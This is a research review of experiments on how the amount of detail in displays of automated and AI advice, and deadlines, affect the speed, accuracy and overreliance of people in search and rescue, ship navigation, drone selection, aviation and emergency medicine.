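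The heat map results greatly weaken the case for a general tradeoff. The heat map brought people's choices much closer to the model than the rings did, and took about the same time. The paths took longer than the heat map without a demonstrated gain in accuracy. On these results, a designer could replace the rings with a heat map and get most or all of the benefit without slowing people down. However, an experiment with 25 people could easily have missed a modest advantage for the paths, so they may still be more accurate.

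People who spent longer on each round did not finish in fewer rounds. The correlation between time per round and number of rounds was .02, or practically zero. This doesn't support the idea that the extra seconds led to better choices. It also doesn't rule out a tradeoff between speed and accuracy, because people may slow down when a search is going badly, which would hide any benefit of taking more time.

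The design leaves other explanations open too:

- Overlapping lines may simply be slower to read than colored areas, so a heat map with just as much information as the paths might not have slowed people at all.
- People could take as long as they liked, so the results don't show which display works best when time is short.
- The participants were students with no need to defend their choices to anyone. Professionals might read the paths faster, or might get more from the rings because they can combine them with what they know about the terrain.

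The tradeoff is nevertheless now described as a general property of transparent displays. *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (Zhou, Twardy and colleagues, 2026) says that more detail can increase accuracy but also cognitive load and response time. It cites a study by Spatharioti and colleagues rather than this experiment. People in that study searched for information with a language model, which is a different task.

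### Time per decision and time per search

Suppose the difference in rounds is real. Then the display that slowed each decision may still have shortened the search. If a search takes *R* rounds, and each round consists of a decision that takes time *d* and a search by the teams that takes time *s*, the total time is

$$T = R(d + s).$$

In the experiment, the teams' results appeared on the screen immediately, so *s* was close to zero. Multiplying the medians gives 3 × 0.56 ≈ 1.7 minutes for the paths and 6 × 0.41 ≈ 2.5 minutes for the rings. These totals are only illustrative, because the product of two medians is not the median of the total times. The experiment also had no sixth round. Five rounds with the rings would take about 2.1 minutes, which is still longer than with the paths, and the hiker would not have been found.

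Decisions with the paths took about 37 percent longer than with the rings, so when *s* is zero, the paths save time overall only if they reduce the number of rounds by more than 27 percent. In a real search, *s* is much larger. At Wang's figure of about four hours for a team to cover a segment, three rounds take 12 hours and five rounds take 20. The paths add only 9 seconds per decision, so they would save time if they reduced the average number of rounds by even a tenth of a percent.

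The time per round is therefore a poor guide to which display a search planner should use. It would be more useful to know whether the paths lead to better choices than the heat map, but the experiment was too small to show this. The calculation also doesn't apply when someone gets only one chance to act, because there is no later round for a slow decision to save.

### Would it help in a real search?

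Planners on land rarely have a choice between these displays. *Visualising Agent-Based Model Outputs to Enhance Decision-Making in Search and Rescue Operations* (Dacey, Whitsed and Laidlaw, 2025) reports that there is no evidence that search teams use any spatial model beyond the rings to decide where to search. Koester is a little more positive about agent-based models and names two systems, SAROPS and LandSAR, but describes many others as "not ready for prime time".

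Dacey and colleagues give several reasons for the slow uptake. Teams tend to stay with what works and are wary of new technology when time is short. Mapping software costs money and needs trained people, and remote areas may have no reliable power or communications. Their own model, which runs on an ordinary laptop, is also slow with 1,000 simulated people. Waiting for a map uses up a planner's time just as reading one does, and Wang's experiment didn't include that wait.

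Dacey and colleagues make the new maps look like the old ones. They group the model's probabilities into the same bands as the rings, with red for the most likely area and blue for the least likely, and can print the result as a transparent layer over a paper map. This discards some detail, but a planner who already knows the rings can understand it quickly. The design resembles the heat map more than the paths, which is sensible given Wang's results. However, Dacey and colleagues chose it because it is familiar, and they have not yet used it in an urgent search.

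The accuracy of the models is a bigger obstacle than the choice of display. The University of Glasgow's *Computer model that ‘thinks’ like a missing person* (2025) describes a similar system, whose simulated people head for water, trees, buildings, paths or roads. On a digital version of the Isle of Arran, they ended up in the kinds of places where research shows lost people are most often found. But the team had used the same research to build the model, so this is a limited test, and the team says the system needs more validation before anyone uses it in a real search. If a model's prediction is wrong, a display that makes planners more likely to agree with it will make the search worse.

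Koester also warns of "scenario lock", in which a planner settles on one explanation of what happened and stops considering others. Simulated paths that lead in several directions might help prevent this, while a single bright patch on a heat map might encourage it. Wang's experiment didn't test either possibility, because the students had no competing explanations of what happened to the hiker to consider.

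Professionals may want something different from what suited the students. Wang showed the displays to a search professional, who wanted to see where the person was likely to be later as well as now. The software could show predictions for up to 12 hours ahead, but Wang had left them out of the experiment because novices in a pilot found them confusing. The professional also relied on the map more than on the model, so even an informative display could do harm if it covers up the terrain. Wang concluded from the experiment that displays might need to change their level of detail to suit the user, and tested one version of this in a second study.

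Zhou and colleagues interviewed eight police officers from five agencies in Virginia. The officers still plan searches using several mapping tools and a printed guide to lost-person behavior. Commanders also have to be able to explain afterwards why they searched one area before another, so they need a record of the reasons for each assignment, even if nobody has time to read it during the search.

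## Does more detail slow operators of ships, drones and control systems?

More detail slowed professional navigators who were working out what an automated ship was about to do. People choosing between drones decided faster when they had more detail, and people looking for a hostile ship among harmless ones needed about as many moves either way. The experiments differ in too many ways to show why the results differ. The most likely reason is that the detail saved some people work they would otherwise have done themselves and gave others more to read.

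### Navigators understood more but took longer

In the experiment by van de Merwe and colleagues, 34 navigators had to interpret what an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings was doing in 16 traffic situations of varying complexity. They did not steer. The four displays differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. With more transparent displays, the navigators had better awareness of the situation and no higher workload. But when the display included the system's reasoning, they took longer to understand its decisions and planned actions.

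Careless design is an unlikely cause. The researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators at work and later developed the displays in workshops with five, according to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the dissertation that includes the experiment.

Complex traffic made the navigators slower and raised their workload with every display. It also tended to reduce their awareness of the situation, though the more transparent displays kept it from reducing their understanding of the system's reasoning. The added detail therefore helped in the situations that already took the most time. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise developers to be careful about using such displays where time is critical.

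The navigators gained understanding, which may or may not lead to more correct decisions, so this is not quite a speed–accuracy tradeoff. The experiment also timed how long they took to understand the system, not how long they would have taken to decide whether to override it. A navigator who already knows the system's reasons might decide sooner.

### Drone operators decided faster

In two experiments at the University of Western Australia, more detail saved time. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) asked 193 students and local residents to choose between two uncrewed vehicles, such as drones, for each of 120 missions. Each vehicle had figures for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot it, and hazards on the route could change any of these. A simulated adviser calculated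 the final figures and recommended a vehicle, but it sometimes missed a hazard or misjudged a hazard's effect. Participants also had to say whether the adviser's information was accurate.

Both displays showed the adviser's final figures as bars on a graph. The more detailed one also showed the original figures, an icon for each hazard the adviser had taken into account, and the amount it had added or subtracted. Suppose a storm delays a drone by 14 minutes but the adviser adds only 10. With the more detailed display, a person can compare the 10 on the graph with the 14 on the map. With the less detailed one, they have to add the delay to the original travel time and check the total against the adviser's final figure.

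People took an average of 13.5 seconds to make a correct decision with the more detailed display and 18.0 seconds with the less detailed one. They also rated their workload lower with more detail, at an average of 53.0 out of 100 compared with 57.6. When the recommendation was right, they accepted it and correctly judged the information behind it 94 percent of the time with more detail and 88 percent with less.

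The benefit depended on how reliable the adviser was. With the less detailed display, people did worse on good recommendations when the adviser was correct in 65 percent of missions than when it was correct in 90 percent. With the more detailed display, they did about equally well at both levels. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that detail stops people from rejecting good advice just because the adviser is often wrong. That is plausible, but their score also counts accepting the right vehicle while misjudging the information as a failure, so better judgments of the information may explain part of the improvement.

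Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found a smaller reduction in decision time in a similar task. Each of the 131 students did 100 missions with a less detailed display and 100 with a more detailed one, and only had to choose a vehicle. The adviser was right 75 percent of the time. Correct decisions took 10.7 seconds with more detail and 11.7 with less, and the students rated the workload slightly lower with more detail (4.2 compared with 4.5 on a ten-point scale). They accepted good advice about 91 percent of the time with more detail and about 86 percent with less.

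These rates, combined with how often the students rejected bad advice, imply that they chose the right vehicle in about 86 or 87 percent of missions with the more detailed display and 82 or 83 percent with the less detailed one. During earlier practice missions without any advice, they took about 14 seconds and were right about 83 percent of the time. The less detailed advice may therefore have saved time without making them more accurate. This comparison is rough because the practice came first and people usually improve as they go along.

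About half of the students also saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. On average, this didn't change their speed or accuracy. But with the more detailed display, they took 9.8 seconds when the adviser was highly confident and 10.8 when it was somewhat confident. They also accepted highly confident advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, so the benefits and drawbacks roughly canceled out.

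Neither experiment varied its time limit, but another study from the same laboratory did, using deadlines of 12 and 25 seconds. The time saving isn't guaranteed even in this task, since Tatasciore and colleagues note that one of the laboratory's earlier drone studies found no difference in decision time.

### More detail did not help people catch errors

Nearly all the improvement in the drone experiments came from missions in which the adviser was right. The students tested by Tatasciore and colleagues rejected wrong recommendations about as often with more detail (73 percent of the time) as with less (72 percent), but with more detail they rejected correct ones less often.

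Gegoff and colleagues also found no overall difference in how often people rejected wrong recommendations. When the adviser was reliable in 90 percent of missions, people rejected 65 percent of its wrong recommendations with the more detailed display and 67 percent with the less detailed one. Yet the more detailed display showed the evidence of the mistake, as a missing icon or a wrong number.

Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people didn't look closely at the details when the adviser was usually right. With the more detailed display, participants rejected 76 percent of wrong recommendations from the less reliable adviser, 11 percentage points more than from the reliable one. But the experiment didn't track where participants looked, so they may instead have looked at the details and misunderstood them. The figures for the reliable adviser are also imprecise, because it gave inaccurate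 information in only 12 of the 120 missions, and not all of those mistakes led to a wrong recommendation.

Less checking could partly explain why people were faster, but it's unlikely to be the whole reason. Some of the adviser's good recommendations rested on inaccurate figures, and participants had to spot this to get full credit. The less reliable adviser made more of these mistakes, so anyone who just accepted its advice would have scored badly. But the more detailed display improved scores most with that adviser.

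The students in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment accepted wrong advice about as often with either display, so the experiment doesn't show that more detail increased overreliance. Tatasciore and colleagues still warn that transparency may lead people to rely too much on wrong advice, and they report that the students were more biased toward agreeing with the adviser when they had more detail. But this bias is a statistical measure that also rises when people accept more good advice, as these students did. A 2021 drone study by Bhaskara and colleagues supports the warning better. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, more transparency in that study made people worse at telling good advice from bad and less likely to reject the bad.

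Both Western Australian experiments timed only correct decisions, so their results can't show whether more detail made people quicker or slower to accept bad advice.

### An explanation that people read but did not need

In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) tested a short written explanation. They analyzed data from 126 people recruited online, who had to identify the one hostile ship among six and say whether it was closing in on their own ship or copying its movements. Participants moved their ship step by step and watched how the others responded.

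In some trials, an algorithm highlighted the most suspicious ship in yellow from the sixth move onward. Half the participants also got a sentence giving the reason, such as how many of the ship's last 15 moves had copied the participant's own.

People did read the sentence, taking 2.3 seconds over the move on which it first appeared, compared with 1.7 seconds for the move before. Those who saw only the highlight did not slow down significantly. But the sentence made no significant difference to accuracy or to the number of moves, which averaged 16.5 with it and 15.1 without. A trial lasted about half a minute, at roughly 2 seconds a move, so the extra 0.6 seconds was a minor delay.

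The highlight was far more useful than the sentence. With it, people answered correctly about 75 percent of the time, roughly 25 percentage points more than without it, and needed about 16 moves instead of 20. Once they had picked the right ship, they identified its behavior correctly about 93 percent of the time, with or without the sentence. The sentence mostly repeated what they could see once they knew where to look.

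Another explanation, from Patton and colleagues, is that keeping track of earlier moves used up the working memory people needed to use the sentence. Both explanations could be true. Either way, the sentence didn't help people notice when the highlight was wrong. They accepted a wrong highlight 74 percent of the time with the sentence and 68 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They trusted the algorithm slightly more with the sentence, rating it 5.5 out of 7 instead of 5.0.

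### Did transparency overload Army aviators?

The strongest warning against detail comes from a US Army report, but its data don't clearly support the warning. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 Army aviators did four tasks at once: responding to lights, tuning a radio, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing fuel tanks. When a model estimated that an aviator had too much to do, an automated system either took over one of the tasks or suggested doing so. In two of the four sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the system would act.

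The aviators rated their workload almost the same with the panel (61.0 out of 100) as without it (61.4), but Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and recommend hiding it by default during operations. They base the workload conclusion on a statistical test that combined ten measures, including workload ratings, pupil size, heart rhythm and scores on the four tasks. A significant result on this test shows that some combination of the measures differed between the displays, which could happen without the aviators being under more strain.

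When Vogl and colleagues tested each measure separately, only how efficiently the aviators multitasked and how well they responded to the lights differed significantly between the displays. They write that both got worse with the panel, but their table of averages suggests that both got better. They reversed the sign of these scores so that a higher number would mean more workload, and the averages in the table are lower with the panel. With the original signs restored, the average score for the lights was 67.5 with the panel and 65.2 without it.

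The situation awareness results contain a similar contradiction. The text says that aviators were better at predicting what would happen next without the panel, but in the table they scored about 0.63 out of 1 on these questions with the panel and 0.29 without it. The table does support the claim that they understood the current situation better without the panel (0.78 compared with 0.70).

If the table is right, the panel may have helped with some of the work. The report combines speed and accuracy into one score for the lights and another for the radio, with no separate response times, so we can't tell whether the aviators traded speed for accuracy.

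### What reviews and other experiments add

Reviews of earlier research are more favorable to transparency. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, examined 17 experiments, about half of them military. They found a general trend toward better awareness and performance without added workload when people were supervising a system or responding to its proposals. But the experiments measured performance in different ways, so the trend doesn't show how transparency affects speed in particular.

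Patton and colleagues, who include Wickens, cite a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) as evidence that explaining a system's reasoning usually improves the joint performance of people and automation. Tatasciore and colleagues cite it among reviews that found people used advice more accurately without taking longer or having a higher workload. Even if detail doesn't slow people on average, it could still slow them in some tasks and speed them up in others.

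It is unclear whether more detail slowed people in one experiment. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, measured response time, workload and trust while a simulated agent helped people defend a base. Tatasciore and colleagues list it among studies in which transparency had no time cost. Wang and Lau, in their work on the search and rescue displays, give two opposite accounts of its effect on response time. None of these descriptions is reliable enough to support a claim about speed.

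Control room operators supervise a whole plant instead of judging one recommendation at a time. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2021) reports three experiments on nuclear plant control. Transparency improved performance in the two where the automation controlled individual components. It did not in the third, where the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays. Operators may find automation with such broad control harder to follow, or they may have been slowed by having another screen to watch. The third experiment changed both, so it can't show which mattered.

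### Why do the results differ?

The four experiments that timed people differ in several ways that could explain the split:

| Experiment | Added detail | Practice with the displays | What the researchers timed | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van de Merwe and colleagues | The system's reasoning | 16 traffic situations in all | Understanding the system's decisions and plans | Slower |
| Gegoff and colleagues | The calculation behind each figure | 120 missions with one display | Making a correct choice | 4.5 seconds faster |
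| Tatasciore and colleagues | Comparisons and calculations | 100 missions with each display | Making a correct choice | 1 second faster |
| Patton and colleagues | A written reason for the highlight | 16 trials with the highlight | Making each move | 0.6 seconds slower when the reason first appeared |

Gegoff and colleagues think format probably explains the faster times in their experiment. They used icons and graphs, whereas most earlier studies used text, which may take more effort to read. But none of these experiments tests this directly. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, both displays used graphs and differed in how much information they contained. A proper test would show the same facts as sentences to one group and as icons to another. Patton and colleagues' result also suggests that a short sentence doesn't necessarily take long to read.

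Expertise might also matter, since the people who slowed down were professionals and those who sped up were mostly students. An experienced navigator may already have a quick way of judging a situation and gain little time from an explanation. But the explanation didn't speed up Patton and colleagues' participants either, and they had no special training for their task. Tatasciore and colleagues also note that, in studies of experts doing more realistic tasks, transparency has generally improved performance.

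The drone participants had much more practice than the navigators and the ship hunters. They watched training videos, did at least 100 missions with the more detailed display and got feedback after every one, so they had plenty of time to learn where to look and which icons to ignore. Someone who uses a display only in rare emergencies may therefore save less time than the drone results suggest.

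What the researchers timed probably matters more than format or expertise. Van de Merwe and colleagues timed how long people took to understand the system, which included time spent reading the reasoning but not any time the reasoning might have saved in a later decision. The drone experiments timed the whole process, from seeing the mission to choosing a vehicle.

The best explanation, though, is probably how much work the detail replaced. In the drone task, people needed to check the adviser's figures, and the more detailed display did part of the arithmetic for them. This would also explain why the detail saved more time in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, where participants had to judge the figures on every mission, than in Tatasciore and colleagues', where they only had to choose. The hostile-ship explanation replaced very little work, because people could already see what the highlighted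 ship was doing. The navigators could probably work out their system's decision without studying its reasons, so the reasons gave them more to take in.

This explanation fits all four results, but it comes from comparing experiments after the fact. To test it, researchers could give navigators the same display with and without the system's reasoning, and ask half of them only what the ship will do next and the other half whether to override the system. If the explanation is right, the reasoning should slow the first group more than the second, and might make the second group faster.

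## What changes when people have a deadline?

People use an AI system's advice less well when they have less time, and more detail has not prevented this. In a drone experiment, people did better overall with a more detailed display, but they still did worse when the deadline was shorter. In a study of hotel reviews, written explanations helped only when people had no time limit. Most other research on deadlines varies something other than the amount of detail, such as whether the advice comes before or after the person's own answer.

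### More detail with 12 seconds to decide

*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024) used a version of the drone task described above, in which people had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject a recommended vehicle for each mission. They used the advice less accurately and rated their workload higher when they had only 12 seconds. With the more detailed display, they used the advice more accurately, trusted the system more and found it more usable. But the added detail did not reduce the harm from the shorter deadline.

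More detail could still help people in a hurry, despite that last result. They could do better with the more detailed display at both deadlines and still lose just as much accuracy when their time is cut from 25 seconds to 12. To reduce that loss, the detail would have to help more at 12 seconds than at 25.

The curve of accuracy over time from the first section shows how this can happen. In an invented example, people choosing between two drones start at 50 percent accuracy, the level of guessing. They can begin to use the less detailed display after 2 seconds and the more detailed one after 4. Their accuracy then rises at the same rate (*β* = 0.2 per second) toward a ceiling of 80 percent with less detail and 88 percent with more.

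| Deadline | Less detailed display | More detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 80% correct | 87% correct |
| 12 seconds | 76% correct | 80% correct |
| 5 seconds | 64% correct | 57% correct |

In this example, the more detailed display is better at both deadlines Tatasciore and Loft used, although people lose more accuracy with it when the deadline shortens. With a 5-second deadline it is worse, because people have hardly finished reading. An experiment with two deadlines can't show whether the real curves cross like this, or where.

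Twelve seconds is also not very short for this task. In the later experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, correct decisions took 11 or 12 seconds on average, though those students had practiced a lot. The result is therefore weak evidence of how someone would do with 4 seconds.

Tatasciore and Loft suggest, plausibly, that time pressure can affect how people process the extra detail, but people would also do worse if the shorter deadline just left them less time for everything, including the mission map. The experiment also doesn't show whether detail saves time, because the deadlines limited how long people could take. For that reason, *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) excluded this experiment when pooling decision times from the laboratory's drone experiments.

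They pooled the accuracy results from six experiments, including the one with deadlines, and found the same pattern as in the individual drone studies. More detail helped people accept right advice but not reject wrong advice. The lack of help with wrong advice is a particular problem under a deadline because, according to Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Tatasciore and Loft's participants caught fewer of the AI's errors when they had only 12 seconds.

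The effect of more detail may also differ between people in ways an average doesn't show. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) reports that more detail improved accuracy for people with higher attentional control, the ability to stay focused on relevant information, but not for people with lower control. If a deadline strains attention, it might remove this benefit for some users but not others.

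### Advice before or after the person's own answer

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people online to prescribe medicine for sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. In one puzzle, an alien with migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure needed tranquilizers, but low blood pressure was not on the list, so participants had to work it out from another rule. When the AI recommended a medicine, it gave an intermediate symptom like this as its reason.

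Each alien had two correct medicines, and the better one treated more of the symptoms. Participants scored 1 for the better medicine, 0.5 for the inferior one and 0 for anything else. The AI recommended the better medicine 60 percent of the time, the inferior one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent, so its own average score was 70 percent (0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5). Swaroop and colleagues counted an answer as overreliance when it matched an inferior or wrong recommendation from the AI.

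Some participants saw the advice and its reason along with the puzzle. Others answered on their own first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. A third group got a random mixture of these two formats and puzzles without advice, and a smaller group never got advice.

Swaroop and colleagues created time pressure with two timers. One counted down the whole session, and the other counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each alien. The second timer turned orange, then red, then went below zero, but participants could still answer after that.

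In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without the timers. Overreliance on advice shown first was 51 percent without the timers and 56 percent with them, not a significant difference. But people who had worked one timed shift kept up the faster pace after the timers were removed, so the shifts without timers were not a clean comparison.

The second experiment avoided this problem. Its 316 participants each worked for 20 minutes, either with the timers throughout or without them.

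| Help from the AI | No timers: accuracy, time, overreliance | Timers: accuracy, time, overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66%, 86 seconds, – | 51%, 44 seconds, – |
| Advice first | 77%, 76 seconds, 41% | 74%, 41 seconds, 59% |
| Advice second | 79%, 79 seconds, 36% | 76%, 55 seconds, 44% |
| Mixture | 73%, 76 seconds, 50% | 73%, 54 seconds, 44% |

Without timers, the three groups with AI help did not differ significantly in accuracy, time or overreliance. With timers, people who saw the advice first were faster than the other two groups (p = .02 for each comparison) and overrelied on the AI more (p = .04 for each). They also overrelied significantly more than people who saw the advice first without timers (p = .008). Accuracy still did not differ significantly among the groups with AI help.

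Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing the advice first gives a better tradeoff under time pressure. At 41 seconds each, a person shown the advice first can treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes, compared with about 22 at 55 seconds each when the advice comes second. But the two groups may have differed in accuracy. Given the standard errors, the effect of showing the advice second could be anything from a gain of about 6 percentage points to a loss of about 2. A gain of 6 points could justify the extra 14 seconds per alien if a mistake is serious.

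Overreliance rose by 18 points but accuracy fell by only 3, partly because the AI's advice was inferior or wrong for 40 percent of the aliens. The rise therefore affected only about 7 aliens in every 100. Half of that bad advice still earned half a point, and some people who rejected it would have chosen something no better. People in a hurry may also have accepted more of the good advice.

The AI's advice seems to have reduced the harm from the timers. Accuracy was 15 percentage points lower with timers among people who had no AI, but only 3 points lower among those who saw the advice first. This depends on the AI being accurate enough. Anyone who copied every recommendation would have scored about 70 percent, while people working alone with the timers scored 51 percent.

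Swaroop and colleagues varied when the advice appeared, but it came with the same kind of reason whether people saw it first or second. The results therefore can't show whether a bare recommendation would have been better or worse under time pressure, a question they leave for future work. The reason was also easy to check, but it could only help people confirm that a medicine was correct, not that it was the better of the two.

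### People who overrely and people who don't

Some participants overrelied much more than others, so Swaroop and colleagues divided them into two equal groups by how often they had matched the AI's bad advice. People who overrelied in the first 10 minutes of the second experiment were likely to also overrely in the last 10, with or without timers.

People who overrelied less on the AI scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI, whichever form of help they had and whether or not there were timers. When there were timers, people who overrelied more also outscored people without AI, but they did not significantly outscore the AI alone.

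This partly follows from how the groups were defined, since copying bad advice lowers a person's score. A second analysis provides better evidence. It sorted people by their behavior in the first half of the session and measured their accuracy in the second half, with much the same results.

Swaroop and colleagues then looked for the arrangement that worked best for each group under time pressure, using only the participants who got the mixture. They compared easy puzzles with hard ones, which looked similar but took more work to solve. On hard puzzles, the people who overrelied more scored 55 percent when they saw the advice first and 70 percent when they had to answer before seeing it. Answering first took them longer on both kinds of puzzle, but it didn't make them more accurate on the easy ones. The people who overrelied less were about equally accurate on hard puzzles either way, and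 were faster with the advice first.

The rise from 55 to 70 percent justifies another experiment more than it justifies a design rule. It comes from an exploratory analysis of probably about two dozen people, and Swaroop and colleagues report no significance test for it. It is also unclear whether the extra time or the effort of producing an answer helped. A score of 55 percent is well below the AI's average of 70, so these people can't simply have been copying the AI. They must have rejected some good advice too, unless the AI happened to do badly on their puzzles.

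Swaroop and colleagues tested whether several personality traits predict who will overrely on AI and found no significant predictor, but their statistics are inconsistent. For example, they report that a correlation of .35 among 138 people narrowly missed significance, when a correlation that large would easily be significant. Until someone resolves this, a person's behavior in the first few minutes is a safer guide.

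People's reliance also depended on how often they saw the advice first. Without timers, people who only sometimes saw the advice first overrelied on it in those cases more than people who always saw it first. With timers, this difference disappeared, perhaps because time pressure had already raised overreliance.

### Explanations with a 30-second limit

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) varied both the explanation and the time limit. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task people do only slightly better than chance. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. One group saw only the AI's answer. Another also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it, and the third saw the answer with a short written reason.

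Each participant judged 24 reviews. For eight, they earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. For another eight, they had no time limit but lost money for each mistake. For the rest, they simply earned a bonus for each correct answer.

Haduong and Smith measured how often people switched from a wrong answer to a right one after good advice, and how often they kept a right answer despite bad advice. Without added pressure, people who saw written reasons did better on both measures. With the time limit, both measures fell significantly in that group, and the benefit disappeared. Across all conditions, people with written reasons were still the most accurate.

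Haduong and Smith say the time limit led people to rely more on the AI, and some participants described doing this. But greater reliance doesn't explain the whole pattern. People who follow an AI more readily should adopt more of its good advice as well as more of its bad advice, but people shown written reasons adopted less of the good advice. They seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad.

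These written reasons didn't show how the AI had reached its answer, because ChatGPT wrote them after being told which answer to defend. In the drone task, by contrast, people could compare the AI's figures with the map. The reviews were also chosen so that the AI was wrong half the time. The experiment shows that a time limit can cancel the benefit of a persuasive paragraph, but people might cope better with detail they can check quickly.

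Under the threat of losing money, people instead spent 40 percent longer on their first answer and 10 percent longer considering the advice, but they were not clearly more accurate. Extra time may not help much when people can barely do the task.

### Timers can make people rush

With the 30-second limit, Haduong and Smith's participants took about 20 seconds per review, down from about 30 without one. Haduong and Smith conclude that people were rushing despite having plenty of time. But someone who averages 30 seconds takes longer than that on many answers, so they have to aim for less than 30 to be reasonably sure of the bonus. Swaroop and colleagues' participants also went faster than the recommended time, taking 41 seconds when they saw the advice first.

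A time limit doesn't necessarily put people under pressure, according to a paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The paper describes models that compare the time a task requires with the time available. By that standard, the 60 seconds recommended for each alien were demanding, because people without timers took 76 to 86 seconds. The same limit would put almost no pressure on someone choosing a drone. Experimenters who report a deadline should therefore also report how long people take without one.

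Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, review how time pressure narrows attention to the most noticeable information. They recommend giving people information in amounts that suit the situation. They also note that experts often have shortcuts that work well in a hurry, which the novices in most of these experiments lacked. Their advice is based on earlier research and expert workshops, and they did not test it in an experiment.

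### Do deadlines increase overreliance?

According to *Offloading Score* (2026), there is robust evidence that time pressure increases reliance on external tools. The paper uses this to test a new measure of reliance on AI, which should give higher scores to programmers with one hour for a task than to those with four. It cites Swaroop and colleagues and Haduong and Smith, among others, but their results are less uniform than "robust" suggests. In the second alien experiment, overreliance was clearly higher with timers when people saw the advice first, only marginally higher when they saw it second, and no higher with the mixture.

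A pathology experiment gives clearer evidence that people rely more on AI under time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 people gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it (p = .017). The weight measures how far people move from their own estimate toward the AI's. Accepting either good or bad advice raises it, so the increase does not necessarily mean greater overreliance.

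Rieger and Manzey (2020) had people screen luggage X-rays with or without an automated aid. Salatino and colleagues say that participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds. They report that the shorter limit affected performance with or without the aid, and that participants agreed with many of the aid's incorrect recommendations. Because performance suffered even without the aid, overreliance can't be the only cause.

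Salatino and colleagues gave 36 military cadets and officers 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to launch a simulated drone attack, with and without advice from an AI. They expected the shorter limit to increase overreliance on the AI, but they analyzed how often participants attacked, not how often they followed bad advice. They report that the time limit had no effect on how often participants attacked. Participants felt slightly less responsible with 4 seconds (70.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 73.3) and with the AI's advice (69.1 compared with 75.2). Feeling less responsible might lead someone to check advice less carefully, but the experiment didn't test this.

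In a 2023 study that Swaroop and colleagues describe, Cao, Gomez and Huang showed people AI advice after they had given an initial answer, and limited the time for each stage separately. Giving people less time for the initial answer did not consistently make them rely more on the AI. When they had less time to reconsider, they usually relied on it less, perhaps because they only had time to keep their first answer. A deadline can therefore favor whichever answer comes first, the AI's or the person's own.

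A newer experiment on timing is harder to interpret. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people in virtual reality identified targets from a simulated drone, with 2.5 seconds to respond. One AI gave faster advice, and the other gave more accurate advice. When the advice was wrong, people were right 50 percent of the time with the faster AI and 61 percent with the slower one.

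Baker and colleagues attribute the lower figure to "blind compliance", but people resisted the wrong advice in about half of the cases. There were only two possible answers, so if they had followed it blindly, they would have been right almost none of the time. The two AIs differed in accuracy as well as speed, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of timing. Still, people were misled less often by the slower, more accurate AI, even though they might be expected to trust it more. The delay may well have helped them form their own view first. Baker and colleagues also report that teams of eight completely overcame the slow AI's errors, but they simulated those teams by combining the answers of people who had worked alone.

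## How much detail helps emergency clinicians and responders?

Emergency workers often have to take in information while they listen, move and use their hands. In an experiment with trauma clinicians, a display that both summarized the patient's condition and recommended treatment improved decisions without slowing them, but the summary alone had no clear benefit. Paramedics sorted casualties much more accurately with a step-by-step procedure on smart glasses, but took twice as long. The other headset experiments covered here, mostly with students, suggest that the position of information can matter as much as the amount.

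### A display for trauma teams

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) designed displays for trauma resuscitation, in which a hospital team stabilizes a badly injured patient and decides on urgent treatment. They first surveyed 19 physicians at a children's hospital. Seventeen wanted an AI system to show which treatment it recommended, 15 wanted the probability that the patient would receive that treatment, and 15 wanted the patient information behind the estimate. Only three wanted to see how the model had been developed, and only three wanted to see how well it performed.

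Nine emergency physicians then commented on mock-ups. They wanted a concise display that highlighted abnormal findings and showed whether vital signs were getting better or worse. Some found a probability or risk level hard to act on. One said that "medium risk" left it unclear whether the system was recommending treatment. They still wanted to be free to ignore a recommendation they thought was wrong.

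Mastrianni and colleagues built two displays from these comments. One summarizes the patient's injuries, vital signs and examination findings. The other adds a risk estimate and a recommendation for or against each of two treatments, a blood transfusion and neurosurgery.

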